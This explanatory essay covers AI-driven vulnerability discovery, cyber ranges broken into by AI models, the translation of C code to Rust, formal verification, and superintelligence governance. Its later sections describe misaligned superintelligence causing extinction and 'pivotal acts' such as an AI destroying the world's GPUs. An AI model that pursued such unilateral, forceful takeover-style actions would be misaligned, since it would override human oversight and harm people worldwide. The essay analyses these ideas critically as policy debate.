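Patching faster also carries risks, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. Suppose each patch has a 0.1% chance of disrupting an organisation's work. Installing 100 patches in a month gives a 9.5% chance of at least one disruption in that month, and installing 200 gives an 18% chance. An organisation that must install twice as many patches may also test each one less.

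Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press described the events in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

Officials tied only the NSA's outage to patching. The director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. The timing may have been a coincidence. One confirmed case is not enough to tell how often hurried patching causes failures, but it shows that even an agency with exceptional technical skill can damage its own systems this way.

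### Who gets the strongest models first

In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing the model to the public. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Only "a handful of organisations" had access, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The aim is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

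Attackers would gain a great deal from such tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own. In December 2026 the institute reported much stronger results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

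The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access. A real attack would be harder. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and a model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April. Models that help defenders also learn skills attackers can use directly. GPT-6 Cyber, which found the 81 flaws in Firefox, also reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and built working attacks from 948 of them.

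Extending the earlier example shows how much a head start can help defenders. A program has 1,000 flaws, and in each round the defenders have a 5% chance of finding each remaining one. Attackers later get the same model, and from then on each side is equally likely to find a flaw first.

| Defenders' head start | Flaws left when attackers start | Flaws attackers find first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 |
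| 30 rounds | 215 | 107 |
| 60 rounds | 46 | 23 |
| 90 rounds | 10 | 5 |

The first few rounds help the most by far, so even a short head start is valuable. Mozilla believes that early access let it remove many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. But the head start may not last long. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, about four months after Mozilla's announcement, and Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some flaws that stronger models found earlier.

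The same table is an argument against selective access, because everyone outside the programme starts in the first row. Small companies and volunteers write much of the software that larger organisations depend on, and many of them would be slow to get access or to deal with the results. A private company also decides who counts as a defender. It may favour its customers or its own country, and outsiders cannot easily check its claims about a model they are not allowed to use.

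Restricted programmes also concentrate risk. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Someone who stole a list of them would have thousands of targets, and could find more by stealing the model itself. A secret catalogue of dangerous viruses raises a similar objection, but a software flaw loses most of its usefulness to attackers once people install the patch. The danger from a leaked list therefore depends on how quickly the software's owners patch the flaws on it.

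Another danger is relying on the same few models to check everything. If every company uses one model that misses 5% of flaws, the remaining flaws are likely to be of the same kinds everywhere, and an attacker who learns to recognise them can look for them in any program. Adding a second model that independently misses 5% would reduce the share to 0.25%. Mozilla has used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives it some protection. But it now depends on two companies for much of its defence, and either could raise its prices, change its rules or lose its lead to a supplier that also serves attackers.

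Giving some defenders early access still seems better than giving nobody a head start, since capable open-weight models are released within months anyway. The case for early access is strongest when the company running the programme widens access steadily and pays for repairs as well as searches, because a project with no spare patching capacity gains little from a longer list of flaws. Wider access also makes theft and misuse more likely, so the company has to judge how many more defenders are worth that risk. No version of the programme can protect people whose routers, cameras or old phones no longer receive updates.

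## Rewriting software so that whole classes of flaw cannot occur

However fast AI finds flaws, patching has to continue for as long as programmers keep adding new ones. Changing the programming language can stop them from making the same mistake again. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, wrote in a post for Bun (2026) that the team could have gone on fixing its crashes "one-off in perpetuity". Instead, he used AI to rewrite Bun in Rust, a language that rules out most errors of that kind.

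### Reading past the end of a list

Suppose a program keeps a list of five names in memory and someone asks for the seventh. If the program is written in C, the 1970s language used for much of the world's basic software, it doesn't normally check that a seventh name exists. It works out where the name would be and returns whatever is stored there, which could be part of a password. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 worked in a similar way. An attacker sent a web server a short message, claimed that it was longer, and got back the message plus whatever came after it in the server's memory.

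Writing past the end of a block of memory can be worse. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach describes a program that sets aside space for an eight-character password near a marker that records whether the password was correct. An attacker who types something longer can overwrite the marker and get in.

Rust prevents these errors in two ways. Every list carries its own length, and the program stops if it tries to use a position that doesn't exist. The compiler, which turns written code into a working program, also tracks which part of the code is responsible for each piece of memory. It rejects code that might use memory after giving it up, so programmers learn of the mistake before anyone runs the program. Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler cannot check, which programmers have to mark as "unsafe".

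### What happened at Google

Roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs such as Chrome and Windows come from memory errors, according to Wallach. The share can be much lower, as in curl, a widely used C program for transferring data. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities so far that year, of which a language like Rust would probably have prevented 14, or 17%.

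In the earlier example, a program always had about 20 flaws because developers kept adding new ones. If Rust prevented 70% of the new flaws, the number would settle at about six, compared with about 17 if it prevented 17% of them.

The best evidence from a large system comes from Google's Android, which had 223 memory vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025, memory vulnerabilities fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust, leaving most of the old code in place. People kept finding flaws in the old code, but the new code added very few.

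*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which Google caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had much longer to search the older code, but even with four more hidden flaws, the Rust rate would be only a thousandth of the older one. Google's programmers also undid larger changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, so the switch seems to have saved work as well.

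### The Great Refactor

Old code improves slowly, and many projects have nobody to search it for flaws. Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed translating it with AI in *The Great Refactor* (August 2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They call for a new non-profit to move 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. It would start with *libraries*, pieces of code that many programs share, and favour those that a few volunteers maintain. Experts would review the translations, and staff would help each library's users to switch.

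The budget comes to $1 a line. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line.

Bradley and Sastry expect savings of about $2 billion. They assume that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix and that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, causing $4.8 million of damage each time. An average vulnerability therefore costs $27,000. The total works out if there is about one vulnerability per thousand lines and 70% are memory errors:

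100,000 × 0.7 × $27,000 ≈ $1.9 billion

At curl's 17%, the saving would be under $500 million, still several times the cost. Both figures assume the translations add no new flaws and everyone installs them, which are the two hardest parts of the plan.

### How TRACTOR translates code

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme in July 2024. The programme aims to translate C automatically into Rust code as good as a skilled Rust programmer's (DARPA, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All*, 2024). Six teams began work in June 2025, with Wallach as programme manager.

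Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe the method of Intel's team:

1. Ordinary software divides the C program into small pieces, such as single functions, and puts them in order so that each piece comes after those it depends on.
2. An AI model translates one piece at a time. It sees the relevant Rust code written so far and examples of how the C program uses the piece.
3. The compiler rejects the translation if it contains any unsafe code, and the model tries again.
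4. A temporary connecting layer lets the remaining C code use the new Rust piece. If tests are available, the tool runs them on the mixed program before moving on.
5. Once everything is in Rust, the tool removes the connecting layer.

The team tried this on 80 test projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 75 of them well enough to pass every test, and GPT-5.4 did the same for 70. Stronger models have appeared since.

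A much larger trial used libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files. The AI translated about 112,000 lines for roughly $2,500, or two cents a line, without using the library's tests. The result compiled with no unsafe code, but some commands crashed immediately, and the model left several file operations as empty placeholders. A developer then spent eight hours and another $6.50 of AI use getting the library through its official benchmark script. Translation has become very cheap, so most of the Great Refactor's $100 million would have to go to checking and adoption.

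### Whether the new program does the same thing

The compiler can confirm that a translation is memory-safe, but not that it behaves like the original. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluates the TRACTOR teams, runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) stress that passing these tests does not prove the versions equivalent.

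It isn't always clear what "equivalent" should mean. If a C program reads past the end of an array, the language doesn't define what should happen, and a faithful translation would reproduce the flaw. The translator could make the program stop with an error or return an empty answer, but another program may depend on the old behaviour. The laboratory currently leaves such cases out of its automatic scores.

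Developers have often tested their translation tools badly. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined 11 AI translators whose developers had published both the C and the Rust. The published translations from all 11 contained defects, 160 in total. The tools' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, and in 81 of those cases they had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. In one of these cases, the translated command printed the last three lines of a file instead of the last three bytes.

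Google took much more care with giflib, a library of about 3,000 lines that reads GIF images. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Google's engineers used Gemini to translate the library from C to Rust, corrected parts by hand and compared the two versions on more than 30 million real images. They also ran 200 million automated tests over six days, which revealed a memory error in the original C. Outside researchers later reported the error as a vulnerability, but Google had already switched to the Rust version, so the flaw did not affect its systems.

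Google then removed the sandbox that had isolated the image reader from the rest of the system, which made the software faster. Gains like this are one reason to seek a decisive fix. But if the new version contains an undiscovered flaw, the system now has one less barrier to contain it.

### Proving that code is correct

*Formal verification* can guarantee much more than memory safety. Someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a mathematical proof shows that the code meets it for every possible input. Testing can rarely show this, because even a function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A short proof can cover all of them.

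The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof that its C code meets its specification. A computer checked every step. The proof rules out any departure from the specification, including reading past the end of a list, which C itself does not prevent. The work also uncovered 144 defects that earlier use had missed.

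DARPA later tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter by giving professional attackers control of one of the less important programs on board. The attackers could not break out of that program into the rest of the system.

The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof has about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools, or about half a day of expert work per line of C. Verification reduces maintenance but does not end it, because programmers have to update the proof when they change the code.

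AI is well suited to this work because a small program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave AI models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a general language for proofs. Most of the programs were short, and AI has since become far better at writing long proofs, so the results don't show what a proof like seL4's would cost today.

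Some TRACTOR teams want to use proofs to check translations. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool intended to verify that the C and Rust versions of a program behave alike. A university team has $5 million for similar work. One of its leaders called this "a complex and unsolved problem" in Grainger College of Engineering's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025).

### Proofs of the wrong thing

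As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot for sorting, but a similar one would be harder to spot in seL4's main specification, which is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code.

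The set-up of a proof can also hide the flaw it is supposed to find. The company Runtime Verification worked on part of the Linux kernel where one step calculates how much memory to reserve and another writes into it. A mismatch between the two had caused a real vulnerability. If the engineers had given the second step plenty of memory, they could have proved it safe, but the proof would have excluded the conditions that caused the problem. Hassnain found a simpler failure in a translator called VERT. In 21 faulty translations that had passed its strictest check, the program never reached the line that should have compared the two versions.

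### Flaws that remain

Memory-safe programs can still have other security flaws. A program may handle memory perfectly and still let any user read any other user's files. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which exposed systems around the world, was in software written in Java, a memory-safe language. Ubuntu's new Rust versions of basic Linux commands have drawn 44 security advisories, none of them for memory errors, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Even a program with no flaws can be insecure if someone installs it with a widely known password.

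Rust's tendency to stop a program when something goes wrong also has a drawback. In November 2025 a Rust program at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, stopped because it did not handle an error, and many websites went down. A crash is usually better than a theft of data, but not when millions of people depend on the service.

Rewriting software doesn't remove flaws in the hardware it runs on. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in 2018, extract secrets by exploiting the way processors do work in advance, and neither Rust nor the original seL4 proof covers them. Code that controls hardware directly often has to stay partly unsafe. A rewrite also can't protect a router or factory controller whose owner never installs it.

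Rewriting software in Rust also concentrates risk in Rust's *standard library*, the basic code that nearly all Rust programs use. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers using AI found memory errors there, including some that ordinary safe code could trigger. Rust's maintainers can fix such an error in one place, but each program normally contains its own copy of the library, so developers still have to rebuild and distribute every affected program.

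A single translator could spread mistakes in the same way. In the libgit2 trial, each piece averaged about 24 lines, so 100 million lines would make roughly 4 million pieces. If the AI got one in 10,000 subtly wrong, there would be about 400 faults. These would be manageable if they were unrelated. But if the model always mistranslated a common C pattern, an attacker who noticed the mistake once could look for it in every translated library, much as an attacker can use one Windows flaw against most of the world's computers. Checking translations with a different model and releasing them gradually would both reduce this danger.

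### When a rewrite is worth it

Stenberg doubts that rewriting is worthwhile. Someone recently used AI to convert curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust for a reported $8,600. In the roughly three weeks this took, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and the Rust version lacks those fixes. Unless the original team switches to the new version, somebody has to maintain both. The new code may also be harder to maintain, since none of the three automated translators examined in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) consistently matched human work.

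This is a strong argument against rewriting curl, which has an active team and relatively few memory errors, but a much weaker one against rewriting a neglected library that reads untrusted files. Wallach says hand-written code for reading complex data formats is arguably the source of 80% of the known vulnerabilities in C and C++. Such code is often small enough to test thoroughly, as giflib was, and developers can run the old and new versions side by side on real files before anyone relies on the new one.

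Rust is easiest to justify for new code, which has no old behaviour to copy and so avoids the one-time risk of translation. For old code, AI bug-finding has weakened the case for rewriting by making the remaining flaws easier to find. It has also made those flaws more dangerous to leave in place, since attackers can search the same code. A library that nobody has time to patch therefore gains the most from a rewrite, but it also needs someone to maintain the new version.

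## Advanced AI: an open-ended halt or a single decisive act

Many AI researchers fear that *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task, might destroy civilisation and leave nobody to correct the mistake. Software companies, by contrast, can usually repair a flaw after an attack reveals it. Some want an international halt to superintelligence development that could last for decades. Others have argued that whoever first builds a safe and very powerful AI should use it to stop everyone else from building their own.

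### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the most general argument for measures this drastic. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

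The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make governments cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
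- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means killing at least 15% of the world's people, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

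Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would eventually make the same discovery.

Restricting materials works for uranium, but not for glass, metal and batteries, which are everywhere. Harsh punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Caution helps only if every laboratory is cautious, because a careless laboratory can follow a careful one.

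Dissuading potential attackers would achieve little. Suppose that a million people would destroy civilisation if they could, and that a new weapon would need somewhere between one and a million of them, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Dissuading half of them would prevent the disaster only if the weapon needed more than 500,000 people, which has a 5% chance.

Bostrom therefore turns to two more general remedies. *Preventive policing* would let governments stop almost any individual or small group before an attack. *Global governance* would make governments cooperate when the stakes were high enough. The world might need both, because policing cannot stop governments from attacking each other, and one country that refused to police its own people could endanger everyone else.

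### Total surveillance and its dangers

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. AI checks the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost $140 per person each year, the total would be less than 1% of world output.

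The system would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the penalty, which comes to at least 8,000 people worldwide. A system that missed one in a thousand of them would let eight through, which is too many if each could start a deadly pandemic. If it also flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would produce about 8 million false alarms, or a thousand for every would-be attacker.

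A surveillance system might also have to exist before anyone knew it was necessary, because a reliable one would take years to build and a blogger could publish a simple recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused.

Bostrom admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". A future government could use the system against its opponents, and surveillance would help a dictator prevent a rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology captured it, no independent country would remain to show that another way of living was better. Bostrom proposes requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, but leaves open how well this would work. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers, and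 says little about the dangers because he considers them well known.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson objected to this omission. He argued that if Bostrom is looking for new advantages of stronger government, somebody should look equally hard for new disadvantages. He also warned that "bad cases make bad law", because it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more government against those that would justify less.

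Hanson also doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous, since he had seen no data showing it. He quoted Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage small groups could do. The most destructive weapons still needed large teams to support them.

This is a fair challenge to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, because a single invention could break the pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap break-ins to a simulated company network also suggest that the evidence on hacking has changed since 2018.

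The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's weak global government. He thinks most people who work on technology assume they live in a friendly world without giving reasons.

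To show how a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole planet alight. The inhabitants could learn of this danger only through the same chemistry that would let them cause it. Nielsen has not done detailed calculations to check the scenario.

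Even so, Nielsen thinks people should be extremely reluctant to accept the surveillance Bostrom describes, and suspects there are other ways out. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, so he expects better designs could prevent many of the worst abuses. Nobody has yet built a system that meets his standard. He is also uneasy that solving technology's problems with more technology keeps moving power to its designers.

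### MIRI's proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based in Berkeley, California, wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. It expects that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would most likely cause human extinction, because nobody knows how to make such an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the *alignment* problem.

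*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, presents a draft treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable until people can build superintelligence safely. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. A pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

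Nobody can measure an AI's abilities until it has been trained, and by then it might be too late. The treaty would therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers could use in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the work |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training at the upper limit would cost about a million dollars, according to a MIRI post explaining these numbers. The ban would start at far less computation than the leading models of 2025 used. A reader pointed out that the European Union's threshold for AI with systemic risk is ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations, and that California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10²⁶.

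Enforcing the limits depends on chips, which are easier to find than software. Advanced AI needs thousands of them, and a few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them with machines that only ASML produces. Countries would have to find their existing chips, track new ones, and move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to sites open to inspectors. Finding a larger group anywhere else would prove a violation, like the "red light" in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably detect groups as small as 16.

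Inspectors would also check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. People could keep using today's AI, and developers could still make specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or driving.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, the two leading countries would share control through a council that has to act unanimously, so each would have the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish for atomic weapons. The council could not formally find either country in breach without that country's consent. Any member could still respond to credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, first with measures such as sanctions and in an emergency with a limited cyber or military attack. Like Russell's ultimatum, this threat is much easier to make against a weak country than against a nuclear power.

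Some countries might refuse to join. MIRI argues that the treaty could work without them if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible as long as those supplies stay concentrated in a few places.

The halt would have no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed on how to make superintelligence safe, and governments could prevent misuse. They think this could take decades. Members would review the treaty every three years, and any member could leave with 12 months' notice.

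During those months, the council could try to prevent the departing country from building superintelligence, which would be very difficult if the country was the United States or China. If the chips were destroyed and the factories closed at the start, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in use because people value today's AI. With those chips, a country could break out much sooner.

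### How a limit on computing erodes

A limit on computing loses its effect as programmers learn to get the same results with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, then to keep capability constant

limit after t years = starting limit ÷ gᵗ

Scher and colleagues used an older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, that efficiency improves threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many AI tests on a single scale to compare models that had never been run on the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776, in five years, from 10²⁴ operations to about 1.3 × 10²⁰.

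By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would need 730 days to carry out 10²⁴ operations, long enough that somebody might notice. If training became six times more efficient each year, after five years the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over two hours. An ordinary home computer, which has between a tenth and a third of the power of one H100, could do it in roughly five to 15 days, so inspectors would have to monitor people's homes as well as data centres.

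Training below 10²² operations needs no approval, so the time before such a small run can match today's 10²⁴ is also important.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit needed after five years | Years until 10²² operations do the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 |

The last two rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at how much less computing later models needed to match earlier ones between 2023 and 2025. A reader objected in the paper's discussion that most of this result came from a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous amounts of computing to compensate for poor algorithms. Later models could therefore easily match them with less. Extending the 60-fold rate for five years also implies, absurdly,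 that one H100 could train a model of this kind in less than two seconds.

Even the sixfold rate may be too high for small computers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some improvements help only in very large training runs. The *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, made large training runs 10 to 50 times as efficient. A halt that stopped large runs would also stop people from discovering and using some of these improvements.

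Chips are getting cheaper too, which makes the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this would reduce the cost of a million-dollar training run to about $35 in five years.

Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate puts the average saving from the transformer at 7.2-fold, almost two years' progress at the threefold rate. Inspectors could prepare for a steady decline, but they might get no warning of the next jump.

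California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, 100 times MIRI's limit. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a run within MIRI's limit could, in about two and a half years, match one that needs 10²⁶ operations today. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Limiting it would therefore also slow the search for better algorithms.

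### Restricting research and using the time

Scher and colleagues accept that a limit on computing cannot work for long on its own, so their treaty would also restrict research. It would ban work that could greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the computing it needs. It would also restrict research that makes cheating easier, such as ways of training one model across many distant computers.

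Slower progress would make the limit last much longer. A hundredfold margin would last 25 years if efficiency improved by only about 20% a year, but governments would have to keep progress that far below sixfold for a generation.

Governments would have some advantages in enforcing a treaty that restricts AI research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, according to Scher and colleagues, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods from before the treaty. Governments have restricted scientists before. Under a 1946 law, the United States treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. But nuclear scientists needed rare materials to use their ideas, whereas an AI researcher may need only a computer and a short file.

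*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* identifies the automation of AI research as a further difficulty. If AI can do experts' work, governments can no longer find secret projects by tracking a few thousand people. The draft treaty was meant to take effect before this happened, but AI already writes much of the leading companies' software and does some of their research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) warn in the published version that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

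A halt can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails, provided that people use the time to learn how to make AI safe. Waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year's safety research reduced the one-time risk of building superintelligence by more than that year's secret projects added to the danger.

How quickly that research would progress is uncertain. Some AI companies hope AI will do most of it, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI too weak to be dangerous may be unable to solve the problem, while a stronger one may be unsafe to trust with it. But under their own plan, safety researchers would have to study models no more powerful than those available when the halt began, so they might miss problems that appear only in stronger ones.

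### The pivotal act

MIRI has not always put its hopes in a treaty. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a careful developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, could not protect the world simply by holding back. He reasoned that because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, weaker and weaker groups would become able to build an AI that kills everyone. Containment would have to stop all of them for ever, since a single failure would be enough to cause that outcome.

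Yudkowsky thought that survival would therefore require a *pivotal act*, a single large action that ends this period of danger, probably carried out with advanced AI. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He offers it to show how powerful the act would have to be, not as a finished plan.

He also argued that there are "no pivotal weak acts". An AI that wrote well-informed arguments on social media might be fairly safe, but it would not stop another company from building something deadly six months later. An AI that could stop every company in the world would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe itself. Using it would therefore carry a large one-time risk unless its makers had already solved much of the alignment problem.

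Destroying the chips once would not be enough, because companies could build more. Governments would probably treat the group responsible as an enemy and rebuild the factories under military protection. The group, or its AI, would have to keep watching for new chips and be able to resist armies. So an act meant to end the danger for good could easily turn into permanent containment run by the same group.

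The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that even planning such an act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he predicted that a company planning to shut down its rivals by force would have to hire people willing to break into other companies' computers or destroy their property. These employees would find it hard to trust outsiders, and would start to distrust each other as the company grew.

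Employees would also leave and talk. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they would race to get powerful AI first and take more risks with safety. If the company won the race, it would be under pressure to act before anyone could stop it.

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first company to build a safe one must therefore attack the others. Before reaching that point, it could show its most alarming results to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He would even like humanity to have an emergency means of destroying computers that run dangerous AI, as long as AI companies do not control it.

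### A pivotal process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many institutions should bring about the change together, in what he calls a *pivotal process*. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. One organisation might design the devices, another might build them, and each country could decide whether to install them. The world would change in stages, and no single group would have to frighten everyone else.

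Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less alarming only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about destroying GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". He also doubted that Critch's route was realistic, since governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

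Detecting rogue AI would be difficult too. Readers of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* pointed out that a system quick to react would destroy innocent people's computers, while a slow one would miss real threats. Its operators would have to keep updating it as AI changed. An attacker could tamper with the updates, and a mistake like CrowdStrike's faulty file could physically destroy millions of machines.

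Rob Bensinger, who was also at MIRI, welcomed research on pivotal processes but opposed ruling out pivotal acts. He worried that plans with many steps and participants would have more points of failure, and that their complexity would hide their flaws. He also distinguished an action unlikely to cause a disaster from one unlikely to be followed by a disaster. For example, a careful company that did nothing would cause no harm, but a careless rival might destroy the world a year later.

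Bensinger suggested an act that would do less damage than destroying every GPU. An AI would help scientists make working digital copies of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers, running at high speed, could then monitor AI projects around the world and intervene only where necessary. The plan would still require permanent surveillance, and someone would have to choose whose brains to copy.

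The dispute is partly about which mistake is more likely. Suppose five groups could each stop all other AI projects by force, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that its AI is safe enough to use. If any of them can act alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one makes this mistake. If all five have to agree, the chance that they all make it is 1 in 100,000.

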